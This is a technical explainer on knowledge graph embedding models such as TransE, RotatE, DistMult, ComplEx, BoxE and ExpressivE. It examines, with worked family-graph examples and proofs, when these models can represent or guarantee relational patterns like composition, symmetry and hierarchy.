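Starting from Mia at (1, 2, 3), rotating 90° counterclockwise around the z-axis and then the x-axis leads to Karl at (−2, −3, 1), while the reverse order leads to Rosa at (3, 1, 2). Rotations around the same axis still commute, so the model can also represent chains in which order makes no difference.

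Rotate3D uses 3D rotations to capture non-commutative composition, according to *Knowledge Graph Embedding with 3D Compound Geometric Transformations* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The models introduced in that paper combine rotation with shifting, scaling, reflection and shear. *3D Rotation and Translation for Hyperbolic Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2023) combines 3D rotations with shifts in a curved space, also to capture non-commutative composition.

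Another model, QuatE, uses quaternions, which extend complex numbers to one real and three imaginary parts, *i*, *j* and *k*. Their multiplication depends on order, since *ij* = *k* but *ji* = −*k*. QuatE's designers found that scaling each relation's quaternions to length 1 was critical for accuracy. A likely explanation is that multiplying by a unit quaternion, like a rotation, leaves the length of a vector unchanged. Yang, Sha and Hong instead argue that only unit quaternions form a group, but all nonzero quaternions form a group under multiplication.

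Orthogonal matrices extend the idea to any number of dimensions. They include every rotation and reflection, they preserve length, and the inverse of each is its transpose. Tang and colleagues' model, OTE, divides each entity's vector into groups of coordinates and gives each relation one orthogonal matrix per group. Training adjusts an ordinary square matrix, which the Gram–Schmidt procedure then makes orthogonal. The procedure takes the matrix's vectors in turn, subtracts from each whatever overlaps with the earlier ones, and scales the remainder to length 1. OTE trained stably with groups of 5 to 100 coordinates.

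Zhu and Shimodaira (2024), in *Block-Diagonal Orthogonal Relation and Matrix Entity for Knowledge Graph Embedding*, instead use an optimisation method that keeps the matrices orthogonal at every step. Their model, OrthogonalE, reached an MRR of 0.490 on WN18RR with 2×2 matrices and 0.493 with 3×3 matrices. On FB15k-237 the figures were 0.330 and 0.331. The gains from larger matrices are small, and they may not come from handling the order of relations. The 3×3 version has twice as many relation parameters, and 2×2 orthogonal matrices can include reflections, which already make order matter.

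### Several correct answers

The group-theory account treats a relation as a function that maps each head entity to one tail entity. "Has mother" works this way, but "parent of" does not. An exact fit gives Mia's two parents the same vector. If Nora had a second child, Leo, it would also give Mia and Leo the same vector, because transforming Nora's vector gives only one result.

Composing two transformations gives another single transformation, so "grandparent of" also has only one output for each input. All of Karl's grandchildren, including any cousins of Mia, would therefore share a point. 3D rotations have the same limitation, even though their order matters. Cai acknowledges that the group framework may be too rigid for relations with several answers.

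Tang and colleagues try to reduce the problem in two ways. First, OTE scores each group of coordinates separately and adds up the distances. For the query (Sergei Rachmaninoff, profession, ?), the transformed vector can match "pianist" in some groups and "composer" in others, so both answers are fairly close. Second, Tang and colleagues add context to the score by comparing the transformed vector with an average of the predictions from the tail entity's known neighbours, and do the same for the head entity. These extra terms depend on which facts the graph contains, so **M₃** = **M₂M₁** alone no longer determines the composed triple's score.

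The intermediate entity cancels out exactly only if the equality is exact, but exact equality also gives siblings such as Mia and Leo the same embedding. A model that keeps siblings apart can therefore compose relations only approximately.

### Errors add up along the chain

Suppose a model accepts a triple if its distance is at most γ. In TransE, the gap for the composed triple is the sum of the gaps for the two steps:

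**x** + **r₁** + **r₂** − **z** = (**x** + **r₁** − **y**) + (**y** + **r₂** − **z**)

The composed triple's gap is the sum of the two individual gaps, so by the triangle inequality its length is at most 2γ. If both gaps have length γ, the sum has length 2γ when they point the same way, about 1.41γ when they are perpendicular, and zero when they point in opposite directions.

For matrices, the gap splits in a similar way:

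**M₂M₁x** − **z** = **M₂**(**M₁x** − **y**) + (**M₂y** − **z**)

A rotation or other orthogonal matrix doesn't change the size of the first step's error, so the limit is again 2γ. OTE also allows relations to stretch coordinates, so the second step can enlarge the first step's error. Without stretching, the total error after k steps can be up to kγ.

No other choice of **r₃** removes the problem in TransE. For a given **x**, the points that two accepted steps could reach fill a ball of radius 2γ around **x** + **r₁** + **r₂**. The composed relation accepts only points in a ball of radius γ, which cannot contain the larger ball wherever the smaller one is centred. The same argument applies to RotatE, so neither model can guarantee composition for every placement of the entities if all relations share one cutoff. A larger cutoff for **r₃** would solve this, and region-based models in effect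 allow one because they give each relation its own region of accepted pairs.

Sun and colleagues train RotatE with a loss function that converts a distance d into a plausibility, using the logistic function of γ − d. Their best setting on WN18RR was γ = 6, which gives a triple at distance 6 a plausibility of 50% and one at distance 12 a plausibility of about 0.25%. In the worst case, two borderline steps at distance 6 can therefore lead to a conclusion at distance 12, which is almost certainly false by the model's scoring. Link prediction depends only on rank, though, so the right answer can still come first at distance 12 if every other entity is further away.

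### Why multiplying relation vectors is only a heuristic in DistMult and ComplEx

Relations in DistMult don't compose by multiplication as they do in RotatE, even though DistMult also multiplies the head entity's vector by the relation vector. DistMult compares the result with the tail entity's vector by a dot product, which can be high because the two vectors point in roughly similar directions or are long, even if they aren't equal. The tail entity's vector therefore can't replace the transformed head entity's vector when the second relation is applied.

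A small example shows how the chain can break. Let **r₁** and **r₂** both be (1, 1), so that their product is also (1, 1), and let **x** = (2, −1), **y** = (1, 1) and **z** = (−1, 2). The two steps score:

(x, r₁, y): 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1

(y, r₂, z): 1 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 1

But the composed triple scores 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 = −4. ComplEx has the same weakness, since its score is also a dot product once you write out the real and imaginary parts. Sun and colleagues conclude that ComplEx cannot infer composition because it doesn't define a one-to-one mapping from head to tail entities. QuatE rotates the head entity, and its rotations compose, but it also scores by a product, so the composed triple isn't guaranteed a high score.

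Yang and colleagues, who introduced DistMult, modeled composition as multiplication of relation matrices and stated assumptions that would justify it. If entity vectors have length 1, relation matrices preserve that length, and a true triple scores about 1, then the transformed head entity must be close to the tail entity, because two vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 1 only if they are equal. They noted in a footnote that these assumptions may not hold in their implementation. Preserving length is a very restrictive requirement for DistMult, since a diagonal matrix preserves every vector's length only if all its diagonal entries are 1 or −1.

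The heuristic still worked well for finding rules. Yang and colleagues added the parameters of two relations for TransE, or multiplied them for DistMult and full matrices, and looked for relations close to the result. They tested this on the more frequent relations of FB15k, which gave 60,020 possible two-step chains. The two-step rules from DistMult and full matrices gave more accurate predictions than those from the rule-mining program AMIE, and generally more accurate ones than those from TransE. For example, the rule linking a film's budget currency to the currency of the region where its distributor operates was found with multiplication but not with addition.

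DistMult's vectors were better than TransE's for finding which chains match which relations, even though TransE has an exact algebra of composition and DistMult does not. However, Yang and colleagues used the embeddings only to shortlist rules, then ranked them by each rule's confidence in the graph, so the experiment did not test whether DistMult itself gives the conclusions high scores. For three-step rules, full matrices did better than DistMult on the first thousand predictions, which they took as a sign that diagonal matrices are too limited for longer chains.

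### A relation defined by a chain, or only implied by it

*ExpressivE* distinguishes two rules that both go by the name of composition:

Compositional definition: r₁(X, Y) ∧ r₂(Y, Z) ⇔ r₃(X, Z)

General composition: r₁(X, Y) ∧ r₂(Y, Z) ⇒ r₃(X, Z)

"Mother's father" is a compositional definition, because chaining "has mother" with "has father" gives every pair in the relation. "Has grandmother" is not, because a grandmother can be a mother's mother or a father's mother, and each chain gives only some of the pairs.

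TransE and RotatE manage only compositional definition, because the composed transformation determines the third relation completely. If "has grandmother" has to equal the chain through the mother, it has no room for anyone else. Write **m** for "has mother" and **f** for "has father". To fit both kinds of grandmother exactly, TransE needs:

**m** + **m** = **f** + **m**, so **m** = **f**

Because Nora is Mia's mother and Tom is her father, they would then have the same embedding. Non-commutative models also have this problem, because any reversible transformation cancels in the same way.

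The difficulty is just as severe when a relation appears in both the body and the head of a rule. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024), a survey, gives the example that a brother of someone's sister is also that person's brother. In RotatE, rotating by "brother" and then by "sister" must equal rotating by "brother" alone, so the rotation for "sister" must be zero and every sister has the same embedding as her siblings. Transitivity leads to the same result. Cai points out that a relation that equals two applications of itself can only be the identity, so all transitive relations become indistinguishable.

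General composition therefore needs a relation that can hold more pairs than the chain supplies. *ExpressivE* splits this pattern into a compositional definition, which creates an auxiliary relation, and a hierarchy rule, which places that relation inside r₃. The ExpressivE model represents relations as regions, so the region for r₃ can contain the auxiliary relation's region and extend beyond it.

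This distinction explains much of the disagreement between published tables. Sun and colleagues define composition with the one-way arrow and say TransE and RotatE can capture it. *ExpressivE* calls the same formula general composition and says neither model can capture it. Sun and colleagues' proof derives the equation for the relation vectors from three triples that fit exactly, but doesn't address whether the composed relation could also hold for other pairs. For models that score by products, the answer also depends on the rule for composing relation parameters. *Relation Embedding with Dihedral Group in Knowledge Graph* compares such models on the assumption that composition means multiplying these parameters, and warns that other rules might give different answers.

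*ExpressivE* also looks for the distinction in trained models, using the WN18RR test triples that follow from particular rules. On three composition rules that lead to "verb group", a relation between similar verb senses, the ExpressivE model had an MRR of 1.000 and RotatE 0.760. "Verb group" follows from several rules, so the gap is in the predicted direction. But BoxE, a region-based model that supports no form of composition, reached 0.801 to 0.806 on the same rules. "Verb group" is also symmetric, and a model can recover many of its triples from their reverses without composing anything.

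The two models were closer, at 0.621 and 0.599, on a rule that passes a word's topic down from its more general term. *ExpressivE* attributes RotatE's good result to compositional definition, because this was the only rule selected for the topic relation. However, the topic relation appears in both the body and the head of the rule, so an exact definition would force "hypernym" to be the identity. RotatE must have ranked these triples well through an approximation that the exact algebra does not describe.

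## When does a model count as capturing a pattern?

Published results conflict on other patterns too. *ExpressivE* lists hierarchy among the patterns that ComplEx can capture, but Fatemi, Ravanbakhsh and Poole (2018) prove in *Improved Knowledge Graph Embedding using Background Taxonomic Information* that ComplEx cannot enforce it. *ExpressivE* also lists TransE as unable to capture symmetry, but Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues argue in *Loss-aware Pattern Inference* that this limitation was wrongly claimed. Much of the conflict comes from treating four different claims as one.

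| Claim | What has to exist | In the family graph |
|---|---|---|
| Full expressivity | For every possible graph, vectors that separate its true triples from its false ones | Vectors for each of the 2³⁹² ways to mark the 392 possible triples true or false |
| Satisfaction | Some entity and relation vectors with which the rule holds among the graph's own entities | Vectors with which every accepted marriage among the seven people is mutual |
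| Guarantee | Relation parameters with which the rule holds wherever the entities lie | Parameters for "married to" that make marriage mutual for any two vectors |
| Learning | A training run that arrives at such parameters | A model that accepts (Tom, married to, Nora) after training without it |

*ExpressivE* reserves the word "capture" for the guarantee, because a pattern is a statement about relations and it would be unnatural for it to depend on constraints on the entity vectors. *Knowledge Base Embeddings* (2024) also separates ability from guarantee. A method is able to have a property if, for every consistent knowledge base, at least one of its embeddings has that property. A method may be able to have two properties separately but not in the same embedding, such as respecting all the rules and respecting all the facts.

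### Representing any graph

A model is fully expressive if, given enough coordinates, it can separate any set of true triples from any set of false ones. *LowFER* (2020) lists the tensor decomposition models RESCAL, ComplEx, SimplE and TuckER as fully expressive. DistMult is not, because it cannot accept (Nora, parent of, Mia) while rejecting (Mia, parent of, Nora).

The number of coordinates known to be enough can be very large. *TuckER* (2019) gives the known bound for ComplEx as the number of entities times the number of relations, which for FB15k-237 is 14,541 × 237, or about 3.4 million. The bound for SimplE is the smaller of that product and one more than the number of true facts, which is still about 310,000 for FB15k-237.

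Those bounds are sufficient but may not be necessary. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2025) derive the minimum number of coordinates a model needs. Their result applies to any model whose last step is a dot product with the candidate's vector, including DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE. Suppose each entity's vector is a single number, with Nora at 1, Tom at 2 and Mia at 3. The model scores each entity by multiplying its number by another that depends on the query. If the query's number is positive, Mia ranks first, and if it is negative, Nora does. Tom can never rank first, however powerful the network that computes the query's number. In general, a model needs at least n − 1 coordinates to produce every possible ranking of n entities. FB15k-237 would therefore require at least 14,540 coordinates, while models in practice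 have between a hundred and ten thousand.

In practice, a model needs to represent only a particular graph, not every possible one. If no query in that graph has more than c correct answers, a construction that Badreddine and colleagues adapt needs only 2c + 1 coordinates to give every true triple a positive score and every false one a negative score. The number of entities doesn't matter, provided the model can compute any query vector it needs. *TuckER* likewise suggests that real graphs should need far fewer coordinates than the bounds, because facts follow a structure, "otherwise nothing unknown could be predicted".

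A fully expressive model does not necessarily infer missing facts from patterns. *LowFER* describes such a model as able to represent relations of any type, including symmetric and transitive ones. If the graph is complete, the model can do this by storing both directions of every marriage. But it can also store (Nora, married to, Tom) and reject (Tom, married to, Nora). *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?* (Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert, 2018) argues that a model with few coordinates finds more regularities but risks more unwarranted inferences, while one with too many may only memorise the graph.

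### A threshold instead of an exact fit

The usual proof that TransE cannot represent symmetry assumes that **h** + **r** equals **t** for every true triple. Nayyeri and colleagues object that none of the common loss functions enforces this equality, so trained models need not satisfy it. RotatE's loss in effect pushes the distance of a true triple below a threshold γ. TransE's original loss only requires the distance of a true triple to be smaller, by a set margin, than that of a negative triple made from it.

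With a threshold, the conclusion changes. Let **u** = **x** − **y** be the difference between two spouses' vectors, and suppose that both directions of the marriage have a distance of exactly γ:

‖**u** + **r**‖ = γ and ‖**u** − **r**‖ = γ

Squaring both gives:

‖**u**‖² + 2 **u** · **r** + ‖**r**‖² = γ²

‖**u**‖² − 2 **u** · **r** + ‖**r**‖² = γ²

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives **u** · **r** = 0, so the line between the spouses' vectors is perpendicular to **r**. Adding the two equations gives ‖**u**‖² = γ² − ‖**r**‖². If γ is greater than the length of **r**, the spouses have different vectors even though **r** is not zero.

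For example, let **r** = (1, 0) and γ = √2, with Nora at (0, 0) and Tom at (0, 1). The gap from Nora to Tom is (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), and the gap from Tom to Nora is (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1). Both have length √2, so the model accepts both triples.

Nayyeri and colleagues found the same in trained vectors when they varied the threshold from 0 to 25 on symmetric data. At 0, the relation vector shrank to zero and the paired entities moved to the same point. At 25, the vector stayed away from zero, the entities stayed apart, and the model accepted the relation in both directions.

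The threshold also removes two other restrictions on TransE, which Kazemi and Poole derived from exact fits. The first is that if every entity in a group has a relation to itself, the relation must also be symmetric and transitive within the group. The second is that if Nora admires everyone in a group and Tom admires one of them, Tom must admire them all. An exact fit puts everyone Nora admires at a single point, so Tom's translated vector matches either all of them or none. With a threshold, they can lie anywhere in a ball, which can partly overlap with Tom's.

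### Everyone is their own spouse

By the triangle inequality, TransE can accept both directions of a marriage only if ‖**r**‖ is at most the threshold γ. But ‖**r**‖ is also the distance of every triple that relates an entity to itself, because **z** + **r** − **z** = **r** for any **z**. A TransE model that accepts both directions of even one marriage therefore also accepts every triple in which an entity is married to itself.

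In the example, Tom is at distance 1 from himself and √2 from Nora, so he ranks above her as the answer to (Tom, married to, ?). The squared distances to the correct answers in the two directions average ‖**u**‖² + ‖**r**‖². Unless the spouses share a vector, this is more than ‖**r**‖², the squared distance from the person in the query to themselves. That person therefore ranks above the correct answer in at least one direction, whatever the vectors are. Dropping them from the candidates would hide the error without correcting the scores.

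Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues partly acknowledge this in an earlier version of the argument. In the supplement to *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function* (2019), they state that TransE can represent a relation that is "symmetric and reflexive", where reflexive means that every entity has the relation to itself. The theorem in *Loss-aware Pattern Inference* mentions only symmetry. Both papers prove that TransE cannot represent a relation that some entities have to themselves and others do not, such as "employs", since some people are self-employed. TransE is therefore not fully expressive even with a threshold.

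The 2019 paper also introduces TransComplEx, a variant that avoids the problem. It uses complex vectors and compares the shifted head entity with the conjugate of the tail entity:

f(h, r, t) = −‖**h** + **r** − **t̄**‖

With a single coordinate, let Nora be *i*, Tom −*i* and "married to" 0. The conjugate of −*i* is *i* and vice versa, so the distance is 0 both from Nora to Tom and from Tom to Nora, while each is at distance 2 from themselves. Symmetry is also guaranteed here if the real part of **r** is zero, because swapping the entities then only changes the sign of the gap's real part, which leaves the distance the same.

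Nayyeri and colleagues trained TransE, TransComplEx and RotatE with several losses, using 300 coordinates and about 250 negatives per true triple. The table gives the MRR.

| What the loss requires of a true triple | Dataset | TransE | TransComplEx | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A distance of 0 | FB15k-237 | 0.274 | 0.285 | – |
| | WN18RR | 0.193 | 0.312 | – |
| A fixed distance above 0 | FB15k-237 | 0.313 | 0.319 | – |
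| | WN18RR | 0.214 | 0.413 | – |
| A distance of at most γ | FB15k-237 | 0.323 | 0.328 | 0.330 |
| | WN18RR | 0.235 | 0.443 | 0.478 |
| RotatE's own loss | FB15k-237 | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.330 |
| | WN18RR | 0.233 | 0.442 | 0.473 |

The loss clearly affects performance. Replacing a required distance of 0 with an upper limit raises TransE's MRR by 0.042 on WN18RR and by 0.049 on FB15k-237, where the change nearly closes the gap with RotatE.

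On WN18RR, which has symmetric relations such as "similar to" and "verb group", TransE still reaches only about half of RotatE's MRR. Switching from TransE to TransComplEx with the same upper limit adds 0.208 to MRR, five times as much as changing the loss does. Nayyeri and colleagues conclude that TransE's limitations do not come from its scoring function, but their own figures suggest that some do.

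TransE often ranks correct answers on WN18RR near the top but seldom first, which hints at the cause. Under the upper-limit loss, its Hits@10 is 0.539, not far below RotatE's 0.569. The published results that *ExpressivE* collects show this more clearly, with a Hits@1 of 0.013 and a Hits@3 of 0.401 for TransE. One would expect this if the entity in the query often took first place. However, these scores cover all relations together, so they do not isolate symmetry.

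### Rules that hold for every possible vector

TransE can satisfy symmetry, as the example with Nora and Tom shows, but it isn't guaranteed to. With the same **r** = (1, 0) and γ = √2, the triple from an entity at (0, 0) to one at (1, 0) has a distance of 0, but the reverse triple has a distance of 2, which is above the threshold.

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert give the guarantee a geometric form. They concatenate the head and tail entities' vectors, so that each pair of entities becomes one point, and set a threshold for each relation. The points that meet a relation's threshold form its region. A model captures a rule if the rule holds for every point in the space, including points that match no actual pair of entities. For example, "has mother" implies "child of" if the region for "has mother" lies inside the region for "child of". Region-based models, such as those in *Capturing Knowledge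 Graphs and Rules with Octagon Embeddings* (2024), learn these regions directly.

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert include unoccupied points because new entities may arrive later, for instance with vectors computed from a text description. The rules should still hold for these entities without retraining.

By this definition, TransE captures symmetry only if **r** = 0, with or without a threshold. For any other **r**, the model accepts a triple whose head is at **x** and whose tail is a distance γ beyond **x** + **r** in the direction of **r**. The reverse triple has a distance of 2‖**r**‖ + γ, which exceeds the threshold γ, so the model rejects it. The original result therefore still holds despite the objection about losses, but its worst consequence does not, because with **r** = 0 and a threshold above 0, spouses only have to be near each other, not at the same point.

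A second argument by Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert rules out more than symmetry. It applies to any model in which whether two people are married depends only on the difference between their vectors, whatever the threshold. Suppose that wives and husbands each occupy a convex region, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Suppose also that three rules hold: anyone a wife is married to is a husband, every wife has a husband who is married to her, and no one is both a wife and a husband.

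If a wife is at **q**, some husband at **p** is married to her, so the model accepts the difference **q** − **p**. Moving by the same difference from **q** leads to the point 2**q** − **p**, which the model also accepts as married to her, so it must lie in the husbands' region. But **q** is halfway between this point and **p**. Since the husbands' region is convex, the wife is also a husband, which contradicts the third rule.

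### Why bilinear models cannot hold a hierarchy

RESCAL, DistMult and ComplEx are all bilinear models. They score a triple as **h**ᵀ**Mt** and differ in how much they restrict the relation matrix **M**. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert prove that such a model satisfies "R implies S" for all vectors only if R's matrix is a non-negative multiple of S's, except in trivial cases where R holds for no pairs or S holds for all of them.

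The proof shows when some pair of entities must break the rule. With the head entity fixed, each relation's score is a weighted sum of the tail entity's coordinates. If the two relations' weights are not multiples of each other, one can change the tail entity's vector so that R's score stays at its threshold while S's score falls arbitrarily low. Repeating the argument with the tail entity fixed shows that the rule can hold only if the two relations' matrices are multiples of each other.

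In DistMult, for instance, suppose "has mother" has the weights (1, 0) and "child of" has the weights (1, 1), both with a threshold of 1. For a head entity at (1, 1) and a tail entity at (1, −5), "has mother" scores 1 and "child of" scores 1 − 5 = −4. The model therefore accepts the tail entity as the head entity's mother but rejects the head entity as her child.

A single hierarchy rule is still possible. If the weights for "has mother" are half those for "child of" and both thresholds are 1, then a pair counts as "child of" when its "child of" score is at least 1, and as "has mother" when that same score is at least 2. The region for "has mother" lies inside the region for "child of", and in this sense the entry for ComplEx in *ExpressivE* is right. Fatemi and colleagues set a stricter condition, which is that the implied relation must never score lower than the relation that implies it.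 Reversing the sign of the head entity's vector reverses the sign of both scores and so swaps their order. A model with this property can meet the condition only if the two relations always score the same.

A problem arises when several relations imply the same one. "Has mother" and "has father" both imply "child of", so both matrices must be multiples of the matrix for "child of". All three relations then depend on the same quantity and differ only in their thresholds. Whichever of "has mother" and "has father" has the lower threshold accepts every pair that the other accepts. If Mia's mother is Nora and her father is Tom, the model must also accept either Nora as her father or Tom as her mother. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert arrange all relations below a common parent in two chains ordered this way, one for positive thresholds and one for negative ones. The chains in fact join into one,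 because any pair that meets a positive threshold also meets a negative one. The model therefore cannot represent the branches of a real hierarchy.

SimplE shares this limit and has a further one. It satisfies a composition rule for all vectors only if the rule body never holds or the rule head always does. This is because SimplE gives each entity two vectors, one for when it is the head entity and one for when it is the tail entity. In the chain from Mia through Nora to Karl, Nora is the tail entity of the first triple and the head entity of the second. Her two vectors are independent, so one can choose vectors for Mia and Karl that give the conclusion a very low score, and then choose each of Nora's vectors separately to make both triples in the chain true.

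### Does a rule have to hold where there are no entities?

One reply to these results is that link prediction only ranks entities that have a vector, so a rule's failure at (1, −5) does no harm if no entity is there. This also undermines the argument about wives and husbands, which relies on a point where there may be no entity.

Fatemi and colleagues distinguish the entities in the graph from all possible entities, meaning every vector the model permits. They consider it a weaker notion of capturing a rule if the rule holds only for the entities in the graph. Their solution, the SimplE⁺ model, permits only entity vectors with no negative coordinates, which excludes both (1, −5) and the reversed sign. If each coordinate of the implied relation's vector is then at least as large as the matching coordinate of the implying relation's vector, the implied relation always scores at least as high.

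With this restriction, SimplE⁺ is still fully expressive and needs at most one coordinate more than SimplE. It reached an MRR of 0.725 on FB15k and 0.937 on WN18, close to the 0.727 and 0.942 listed for SimplE in the 2019 comparison by Nayyeri and colleagues. A guarantee for "every possible entity" thus depends on which vectors a model permits, and a modest restriction can make it easy to capture a rule that the unrestricted model cannot.

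The details of such restrictions matter because they can force a relation to be symmetric when it shouldn't be. *Improving Knowledge Graph Embedding Using Simple Constraints* also imposes hierarchy rules on ComplEx, but requires the two relation vectors to have equal imaginary parts. Fatemi and colleagues point out that "married to" is symmetric, so its imaginary part is zero. Because being married to someone implies knowing them, "knows" must also have a zero imaginary part, which makes it symmetric too. The model would then predict that a celebrity knows everyone who knows of them.

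A more serious problem with the weaker notion is that it is too easy to meet. For any consistent set of rules of this kind, a fully expressive model can represent the facts together with everything that follows from them under the rules. ComplEx therefore satisfies composition by this test, although its relation vectors do not produce it. The test also doesn't show how a model could recover a missing fact such as (Tom, married to, Nora). Recovering it requires a condition on the relation parameters, such as a real vector for "married to".

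Each definition is useful for a different purpose. Testing for full expressivity reveals errors that no amount of data can correct, such as DistMult's confusion of parents and children. Checking whether a pattern holds among the embedded entities is the right test of whether a scoring function and a loss are compatible with a given graph. The objection about TransE should be read in this sense. The guarantee is the right standard for imposing known rules before training, reading rules off the relation vectors afterwards, or adding new entities without breaking the rules.

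A model can also fall between satisfying a pattern and guaranteeing it. With the full relation matrices that Kim and Kim study, a composition rule holds across the whole space only once enough independent examples support it. With fewer, it still holds for every linear combination of the examples' starting entity vectors.

None of these proofs shows that training will find the right parameters. In *Fantastic Knowledge Graph Embeddings and How to Find the Right Space*, Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues observe that some models proven able to infer patterns perform worse in practice than models without that ability. They suggest considering how many solutions a model has, as well as whether it has one. When a symmetric relation is fitted exactly, TransE has only one solution regardless of the number of coordinates, while RotatE's number of solutions doubles with each added coordinate.

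Even RotatE can allow too few relation vectors. In an example from the same paper, eBay has a business relationship with Amazon, Amazon has a joint project with Microsoft, and eBay is a customer of Microsoft. The first two relations are symmetric, so their vectors contain only 1 and −1. If all three facts fit exactly, the vector for "customer of" is the product of those two vectors, so it also contains only 1 and −1. This makes "customer of" symmetric, which implies that Microsoft is a customer of eBay. RotatE would have more freedom if facts only had to fit within a threshold, but the algebra does not determine whether training uses that freedom.

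## Can one embedding capture a whole set of rules and no others?

In the eBay example, RotatE can represent each rule separately, and the false symmetry appears only when the rules share vectors. Abboud and colleagues object that tables of patterns miss this problem because they show only whether a model can capture one rule of each kind. TransE has the same problem with the two rules for "has grandmother". It can fit either rule exactly, but it can fit both only if "has mother" and "has father" share a vector.

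A set of rules always entails some further rules. If "has mother" implies "child of" and "child of" implies "relative of", then "has mother" implies "relative of", and no embedding can capture the first two without the third. The aim is therefore to find relation parameters that capture every rule the set entails and no others. Any extra rule is a source of false facts and makes it risky to build known rules into a model before training.

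### A relation as a region of the plane

Suppose each entity has a single number. A pair of entities is then a point (x, y) in a plane, with x for the head entity and y for the tail entity, and a relation is the region of points that the model accepts. With n coordinates there are n such planes, and a triple must fall inside the relation's region in every plane. Each rule then corresponds to a condition on the positions of the regions. The table includes one new pattern, mutual exclusion, which means that no pair of entities stands in both relations.

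| Pattern | Condition on non-empty regions |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy, r₁ implies r₂ | In every plane, r₁ lies inside r₂ |
| Intersection, r₁ and r₂ imply r₃ | In every plane, the overlap of r₁ and r₂ lies inside r₃ (if they overlap in all planes) |
| Symmetry | In every plane, the region is its own mirror image across the line x = y |
| Mutual exclusion | In at least one plane, the two regions do not overlap |
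| Composition, r₁ then r₂ implies r₃ | In every plane, the composed region of r₁ and r₂ lies inside r₃ |

The composed region contains (x, z) if there is some y for which (x, y) is in the first region and (y, z) is in the second.

The simplest region is a band, which is TransE with a separate width for each relation. Let "has mother" accept a pair if y − x is between 1 and 2, and "has father" if it is between 3 and 4. A mother's father is then between 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6 above the starting person. If "mother's father" accepts differences from 4 to 6, the embedding captures the rule wherever the two steps fall within their bands. A band from 2 to 6 would also allow pairs that the chain does not produce.

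As with exact shifts, the embedding loses the order of the steps. A father's mother falls in the same range, so no matter how many coordinates the embedding has, it also captures the false rule that a father's mother is a mother's father.

Restricting the head and tail entities separately lets an embedding distinguish the two orders of composition. Suppose every entity is a number from 0 to 3. "Has mother" accepts any pair (x, y) with x at most 2, and "has father" accepts any pair (x, y) with y at least 1. "Has mother" followed by "has father" then accepts pairs (x, z) with x at most 2 and z at least 1. In the reverse order, only the middle entity is restricted, so the chain also accepts pairs such as (3, 0).

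In principle, regions can capture any set of closed-path rules. Pavlović, Sallinger and Schockaert (2024), in *Differentiable Reasoning about Knowledge Graphs with Region-based Graph Neural Networks*, credit this result to Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert, who allowed any convex region in the full space of entity pairs. Such regions can require exponentially many parameters, so practical models use simpler shapes, which cannot capture some sets of rules.

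### BoxE

BoxE gives each entity two vectors, a position and a "bump" that shifts the position of the other entity in a triple. Each relation has two boxes. The model accepts a triple if the head's position plus the tail's bump lies in the first box, and the tail's position plus the head's bump lies in the second.

A relation is symmetric if its two boxes are equal, and two relations are inverses if swapping the boxes of one gives the boxes of the other. One relation implies another if its boxes lie inside the other's. Boxes can nest and overlap freely, so the boxes for "has mother" and "has father" can both lie inside those for "child of" without either relation's boxes containing the other's. Bilinear models cannot represent this pattern.

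BoxE cannot capture rules that chain relations, except with trivial boxes, such as an empty one for a relation in the rule body. If BoxE accepts (Mia, has mother, Nora) and (Nora, has father, Karl), we can add 100 to Mia's and Karl's positions and subtract 100 from Nora's bump. Every sum that the two triples depend on stays the same, so BoxE still accepts both. But the conclusion, which links Mia to Karl, depends on Mia's position plus Karl's bump. That sum rises by 100, which puts it outside any box of ordinary size.

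Abboud and colleagues also state a theorem that BoxE can capture any consistent set of symmetry, antisymmetry, inversion, hierarchy, intersection and mutual exclusion rules. *Capturing Knowledge Graphs and Rules with Octagon Embeddings* gives a counterexample. The counterexample has four broad relations, r₁ to r₄, and four narrow ones, s₁ to s₄. Each narrow relation implies the three broad ones with a different number. Any pair in all three of r₂, r₃ and r₄ is also in s₁, and no pair is in both s₁ and r₁.

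These rules are consistent, but planes cannot hold them:

1. Since s₁ and r₁ exclude each other, their regions must be disjoint in at least one plane.
2. In that plane, any three of the broad regions share a point, because some narrow relation implies all three.
3. By Helly's theorem, if any three of four convex regions in a plane share a point, then all four do.
4. That common point is in r₂, r₃ and r₄, and so in s₁. It is also in r₁, which contradicts step 1.

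The only way to avoid this is to give some relation an empty region. An empty region lies inside every other region, so the embedding captures hierarchy rules that nobody stated. The proof covers every model built from convex regions in separate planes, including BoxE, whose planes pair one entity's position with the other's bump. A single convex region in four dimensions can satisfy the same rules, so the limitation comes from splitting the space into planes.

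Sets of symmetry, inversion, hierarchy and intersection rules are unaffected, and Abboud and colleagues prove that one can build these rules into BoxE before training. When they did this on a sports graph with a known set of such rules, Hits@10 rose from 0.780 to 0.997. Accuracy also improved on test facts that do not follow from the training data under the rules.

### Parallelograms and octagons

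ExpressivE uses two bands per plane, each with its own slope. It accepts the pairs where the bands overlap, which form a parallelogram. For example, suppose "parent of" accepts a pair (x, y) if x is between 0 and 2 and y is between x and x + 1. The parallelogram's corners are then (0, 0), (0, 1), (2, 3) and (2, 2).

Composing this region with itself gives "grandparent of". The person in the middle is the head entity of the second triple, so their number must also be between 0 and 2. The grandchild's number can therefore be anything from x to x + 2, up to a maximum of 3. The resulting region has five corners, at (0, 0), (0, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (2, 2), so it is not a parallelogram. ExpressivE can still capture the rule by giving "grandparent of" a larger parallelogram that contains all five corners, but this also accepts pairs outside the region.

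*ExpressivE* proves that the model can capture each pattern individually, including general composition, but has no corresponding theorem for sets of composition rules. Composed regions are also hard to compute, so checking a trained model for a given rule takes a lot of computation.

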